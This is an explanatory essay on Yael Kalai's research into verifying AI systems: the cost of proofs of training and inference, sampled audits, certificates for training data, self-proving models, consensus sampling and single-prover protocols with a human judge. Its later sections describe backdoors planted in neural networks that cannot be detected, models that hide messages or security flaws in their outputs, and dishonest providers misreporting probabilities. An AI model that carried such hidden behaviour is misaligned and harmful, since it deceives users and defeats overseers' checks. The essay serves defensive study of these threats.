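If the prover overhead is a factor of a thousand, the proof takes as long as 6.3 × 10²⁷ ordinary operations. That factor is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the overhead for a run of this kind. It matches the estimate for zkLoRA, but that estimate is for a single example with few trained weights, and it leaves out the time for commitments.

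Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the company uses 16,384 of them, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Training then takes 11 days and costs about $11 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The proof would take the same GPUs 30 years and cost about $11 billion. With an overhead of 50, close to what the best inference systems achieve, the proof would take a year and a half and cost about $550 million.

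Slow proofs are less of a problem for training than for inference, because training happens once, nobody is waiting for a reply, and one certificate serves every later user. Once the company has recorded the run, it can also prove different updates at the same time on many machines. But this doesn't reduce the total cost, and few companies would pay 50 times the price of a model to prove how they made it. Liang and colleagues call a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for language models, which seems right for now.

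In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only a sample of training updates, which would avoid most of the computation that a full proof requires. The company would commit to its data, architecture and starting weights, and publish hashes of intermediate values as it trains. Devices under an auditor's control would record the traffic between the company's machines, so that the company could not invent a run afterwards. The auditor would then pick updates at random, and the company would rerun and prove them. The proofs would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed.

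They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the GPUs' results reproducible. The estimate leaves out the proofs, and no one has built the whole system. They list thirteen open problems and expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning after the main training run, although many leading models use both.

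As with inference, sampling catches widespread fraud far more reliably than a few false steps. At 5 million tokens per update, the 70-billion-parameter run has 3 million updates. If 1% of them are false, an auditor who checks 1,000 at random is almost certain to find one. If only 300 are false, her chance of finding one is less than 10%. In sum-check, almost any random point reveals a single wrong entry because the extension spreads the error over nearly the whole field, but a raw training record doesn't spread errors this way.

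### Whether the data are good

Kalai immediately raised an objection to her own proposal: "How do you know the data is good?" A company could prove every update and still have trained on false, biased or stolen text. It could even have generated the text with another model trained on the forbidden books. The proof starts from the committed dataset, so it gives no evidence about what happened before the commitment.

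Even a much simpler version of the question is hard. Suppose someone claims to have drawn six random bits and presents 000000. That looks suspicious, while 010001 looks fine, but a fair coin produces each with probability 1/64. A verifier who rejects 000000 will sometimes reject an honest person. If she accepts 010001, a cheat can present that string every time without tossing a coin. Randomness depends on how someone chose the string, so she can't check it from the string alone. Kalai said in 2023 that she and her colleagues were working on what it means for data to come from the right distribution.

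For coin tosses, cryptographers can avoid the problem by controlling the process. The company commits to six bits, say 110100, and the verifier then announces six of her own, say 100101. They write 1 where the two strings differ and 0 where they match, which gives 010001. If either of them chose at random, the result is random. A company could generate its training seed this way, but not its training data. No one has a procedure that generates data typical of hospital patients or English prose on demand, so the verifier has to collect some examples of her own.

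In 2021 Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff built a theory of interactive proofs on that basis. Kalai was not among the authors, though two of them had developed GKR with her. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe the model and extend it. The verifier draws random examples with correct labels. The prover has more data, or can look up the label of any input he likes. The verifier must end up with a rule whose error is at most

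α · opt + ε

except with a small probability δ. Here opt is the lowest error that any rule in an agreed class achieves, α is a factor of at least 1, and ε is a small allowance. Even a prover with unlimited computing power must not be able to make her accept a much worse rule.

One technique is to hide test questions among real ones. Suppose the verifier needs the labels of 20 inputs and already knows the labels of 20 others that look just like them. She mixes them up and asks the prover about all 40. If he falsifies ten labels, the chance that he avoids all her test questions is about 1 in 4,600. This lets her obtain labels for inputs she chooses, although she could collect only random examples herself.

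This can greatly reduce the number of examples the verifier needs. Gur and colleagues consider rules that depend on only k of n input bits. The verifier needs a number of examples proportional to 2ᵏ, however large n is, so for k = 3 she needs no more examples with a million input bits than with ten. But the inputs must be uniformly random bit strings, and the labels are 0 or 1. Human language doesn't meet these conditions, and nobody knows the lowest error that a language model of a given size could reach.

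*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes the need for the learner and user to interact. The learner publishes a model with a certificate, and each user checks the certificate against a small sample of her own data. If the check succeeds, then with high probability the model is as valid for her data as if she had run the learning algorithm on a large sample herself, whatever data the learner used. This replaces Kalai's question about the training data with one that a user can test, provided that she can sample fairly from the situations she cares about.

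The method applies to algorithms that learn through queries for averages over the data. In gradient descent, each query is for the average gradient. Each query depends on the earlier answers, so a learner that reuses the same data gradually overfits to it. For k queries, the best algorithms need a sample that grows roughly as √k. The certificate lists all the answers, which fixes every query in advance, so the user can check all the answers with a sample that grows only as log k. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and log₂(k) is about 20.

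Ngo and Kim's method reduces the data the user needs but not the computation, since she must still replay the whole algorithm. If each weight's gradient counts as one question, the 70-billion-parameter run above would require 2.1 × 10¹⁷ questions, and the certificate would fill more than 200 petabytes at one byte per answer. One of Kalai's proofs might certify the replay, but the user would still have to test the answers on her own sample. For learning algorithms that use randomness, the security proof also treats the hash function as a source of pure randomness, and the guarantee weakens quickly if the algorithm draws fresh randomness many times.

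A much simpler check already works at the scale of language models. In the system built by Liang and colleagues, the company commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the company proves how well the model predicts it. For 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second, and the amount of work doesn't depend on how long the company trained the model. The auditor learns how well the model predicts her text, but not how close that is to the best possible result or what data the model was trained on. She also needs text that the company has never seen. The company can't change the model after it learns her choice, but it may already have trained on the same public documents.

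## What a proof of correct computation leaves unsettled, and where Kalai wants research to go

On ACM ByteCast in 2023, Kalai supposed that a company had proved that it had run its training correctly and that everyone accepted its data. She said people would still not know whether to trust the resulting model, because nobody would understand it. They want it to give the right answer, but for some questions, such as the best way to prevent global warming, "the right answer is not well defined". If an answer comes from Wikipedia, the model can cite the page and the user can look it up. Climate advice has no such page, and Kalai asked what it would mean for the model to answer correctly.

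A model can be executed correctly and still give a false answer, even when the right answer is clear. Suppose a model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the provider attaches a proof of inference. The proof is valid because the committed weights do produce "Sydney" from that prompt and seed. Adding a proof of training would not help, and neither would better cryptography, since even a verifier with a soundness error of zero would accept the proof of inference.

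The proof shows that the provider did not swap in a cheaper model, and the provider cannot later disown the reply. If the promised model answers 98% of a hospital's test questions correctly and a cheaper one answers 90%, a doctor with the proof can rely on the 98% figure, but she still can't tell whether this reply is one of the 2% that are wrong. A talk described in *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also gave medical diagnosis as a reason to want evidence that a service ran the model it claimed.

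### From cloud computing to AI

In 2023, when the podcast host asked what would shape the future of cryptography and computing, Kalai named the verification of language models as the place to focus. At the time, she said she had "nothing to do with LLMs" (large language models) and that her research was unrelated to them, though she was already discussing these questions with Goldwasser and her students.

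By August 2025, Kalai was saying that cryptographers should "ensure the safety of these AI models" (Woods, 2025, *The Expanding Frontier of Modern Cryptography with MIT CSAIL Professor Yael Kalai*). Cryptographers have spent years on a similar problem in cloud computing, but Kalai thinks the resemblance is partly superficial. A cloud client knows what she wants the server to compute, while an AI user doesn't know how the AI should compute the answer. As Kalai puts it, "I just want an answer." Her group therefore has to look for different techniques.

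The difference is clear in GKR, which starts from a circuit that both parties know. Nobody has a circuit for a request like "write me a good contract". The user could take the model itself as the circuit, but she would then get only a proof of inference, which would accept Sydney's replies because the model did compute them.

Kalai also told Woods that she has "literally no idea what the field will look like", whereas she had been able to imagine where big data and quantum computing would lead. Later that month she gave a lecture, *Compressing Proofs Using Cryptography* (2025), at the Lindau Nobel meeting for economists. Lemm (2025) reports in *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that she told the audience the release of AI had left her "actually terrified", because nobody knows how to verify that it is safe. She told journalists that users should treat AI as an adversary for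 their own protection, even if it doesn't mean to mislead them. She wants each answer to carry a certificate of correctness that the user's device can check, with a red X on any answer that fails.

This goes much further than her 2023 proposal, which concerned only how a company had made its model. Her own objection also applies to it. A device would put a red X on Sydney, but it could not fairly decide whether to put one on advice about global warming. At best, such a system would need a third mark for questions that nobody knows how to check.

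### Models that prove their answers

Models can already supply the certificate for some questions. If a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21, a model could reply 3 and add that 3 = 3×21 − 2×30. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must also divide the right-hand side, so no common divisor can exceed 3. Once the user also checks that 3 divides both numbers, she knows the answer is correct. She doesn't need to know which model replied, how its makers trained it or whether the server ran it properly.

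In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum (without Kalai) proposed training "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a verifier that it is correct. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input, but the model has to prove right answers only on typical inputs. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that the approach is for computations that already have interactive proofs. Somebody must therefore have defined a correct answer precisely enough for a verifier to test it.

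### What Kalai's seminar studies

Kalai runs a seminar on machine learning and cryptography at MIT with Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The programme gives a fair idea of the group's interests. Speakers have covered watermarks for AI-generated content, the causes of hallucination, and ways to check a data analysis with fewer samples than the analysis used. None of the listed talks is mainly about proving that a model ran as claimed.

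Several speakers discussed dangers that an inspector cannot detect. In October 2025 Vafa presented a way to plant a backdoor, a hidden means of manipulating a model, in a large class of neural networks. The altered networks are statistically almost indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, even to someone who has all the weights. A proof of inference would not expose the backdoor. A proof of training might prevent it if the company and an outsider chose the random seed together, because the company could not then pick random values for which it knows the trapdoor.

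### An answer that several models would give

In November 2025 Kalai, her husband Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University published a different response to undetectable harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* addresses pictures that hide a message and programs that hide a security flaw. Earlier research shows that nobody can reliably find the message or the flaw by examining the output alone. But a generative model can also compute the probability that it would have produced a given output. A model that hides a secret in a picture gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an honest model does.

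The method takes k models, of which the user hopes that at least s are safe, and a limit of R attempts.

1. Pick one model at random and let it produce a candidate.
2. Have all k models compute their probability of producing that candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

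Suppose three models write a program. Two are safe and the third always inserts a hidden flaw, but the user doesn't know which is which.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.33 | 59% |
| Program B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.33 | 59% |
| Flawed program | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 3% |

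A candidate appears with the average of the probabilities the three models assign it, so the chance that it both appears and passes is the average of the two lowest. One attempt therefore returns the flawed program 1% of the time, a good program 39% of the time and nothing 60% of the time. With five attempts, the method abstains 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵) and returns the flawed program 2.3% of the time. Using a model picked at random would return the flawed program 34% of the time.

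Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In this example, that limit is 5 × 1%, or 5%. The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. That avoids the problem with self-proving models, at least for harms that safe models almost never cause, but the bound helps little with common failures. Adam Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, said that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, may have a 5% chance of working on current models, and that a guarantee of ten times such a risk is of little use.

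How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities, which is 0.39 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.79 in the example. If two of three models are safe and overlap by only 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. The user then needs to allow 44 attempts to guarantee at least a 99% chance of an answer, which raises the bound on the risk to 44 times that of the safe models.

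This becomes a serious problem for long texts, though short answers such as yes or no are much easier to handle. Suppose two harmless models differ only in how they choose between two synonyms, with one picking the first 60% of the time and the other picking it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for one such choice, about 0.04 for 100 independent choices, and less than one in a billion for 1,000. Real models tend to stick to a convention once they have started with it, which increases the overlap, but earlier experiments found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted model write the final text with short hints from larger ones.

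They also tested the method on pictures. Two sources were ordinary copies of Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. In 30 trials the method never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with four attempts it never abstained. This confirms that the mechanism works, but the test avoided the main difficulty because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Thirty trials are also too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12%.

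The method also limits how much of a secret can leak. One reply can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits from an unsafe model, or 2.3 bits with four attempts (R = 4). The card number took 67 bits, so by this bound an attacker would need at least 29 replies. Leaks add up over repeated use, and the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the reported probabilities are accurate. If the third model in the example came from a dishonest provider, that provider could always send the flawed program and report its probability as 0.01, as the other two models do. The method would then accept the program every time it picked the third model. A proof of inference could prevent this if it showed that the committed weights give the reported probability and also covered how the server drew the candidate. Kalai's older work could therefore support her newer work, although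 the paper doesn't combine them.

Consensus sampling limits the damage that a minority of bad models can do, but it cannot detect an error that most of the models share. It would not catch Sydney, for example, if two of the three models usually made the same mistake.

### One prover and a human judge

Kalai's July 2026 paper with Liyan Chen and Zoe Xi returns to interactive proofs and applies them to tasks that depend on human judgment. Other researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Kalai and her coauthors doubt that the two models will be equally able or that one will be truthful, so they use a single prover.

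GKR requires the computation to be written as a circuit, and nobody can write a lawyer's opinion that way. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle. No proof system can be efficient for every computation that consults an oracle, because the result may depend on every answer, and the verifier would then have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, so that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their simplest protocol, the prover commits to the full list of questions and answers, then gives a short proof that those answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier asks the human a random sample of the questions. If the result stays the same with up to 1% of the answers wrong, she asks 200 questions, however long the list is. If more than 1% are wrong, she has at least an 86% chance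 of finding a wrong answer, and asking 600 questions raises that to 99.7%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, they cannot change the result.

Many tasks may fail this requirement. The paper gives the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. One bad clause among 10,000 changes the verdict, and 200 random questions would miss it 98% of the time. The paper suggests asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with random mistakes, but a cheating prover can falsify all the answers about one clause, which are still only one in 10,000 of the total. The method works much better for a question such as whether most of the clauses are clear, unless the true share of clear clauses is close to half. Chen and colleagues list as open questions which tasks are robust and how much such repetition helps. They have not yet tested the protocols in practice.

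A single prover can also be much less helpful than two competing ones. One talk at the MIT seminar considered a learner who must choose the better of two models. If two competing provers help her and one of them is honest, she can come very close to the best choice after looking up a single correct answer, whereas with one prover she would have to look up almost all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £27 million, supported both this paper and Zamir's research. Kalai had described the paper's last open problem to Woods a year earlier. In all these protocols, the verifier has a description of the computation, even if she lacks the computing power to carry it out. Chen and colleagues ask whether anyone could build a protocol for a verifier who has no such description because she is training an AI to do something that no human knows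 how to do.
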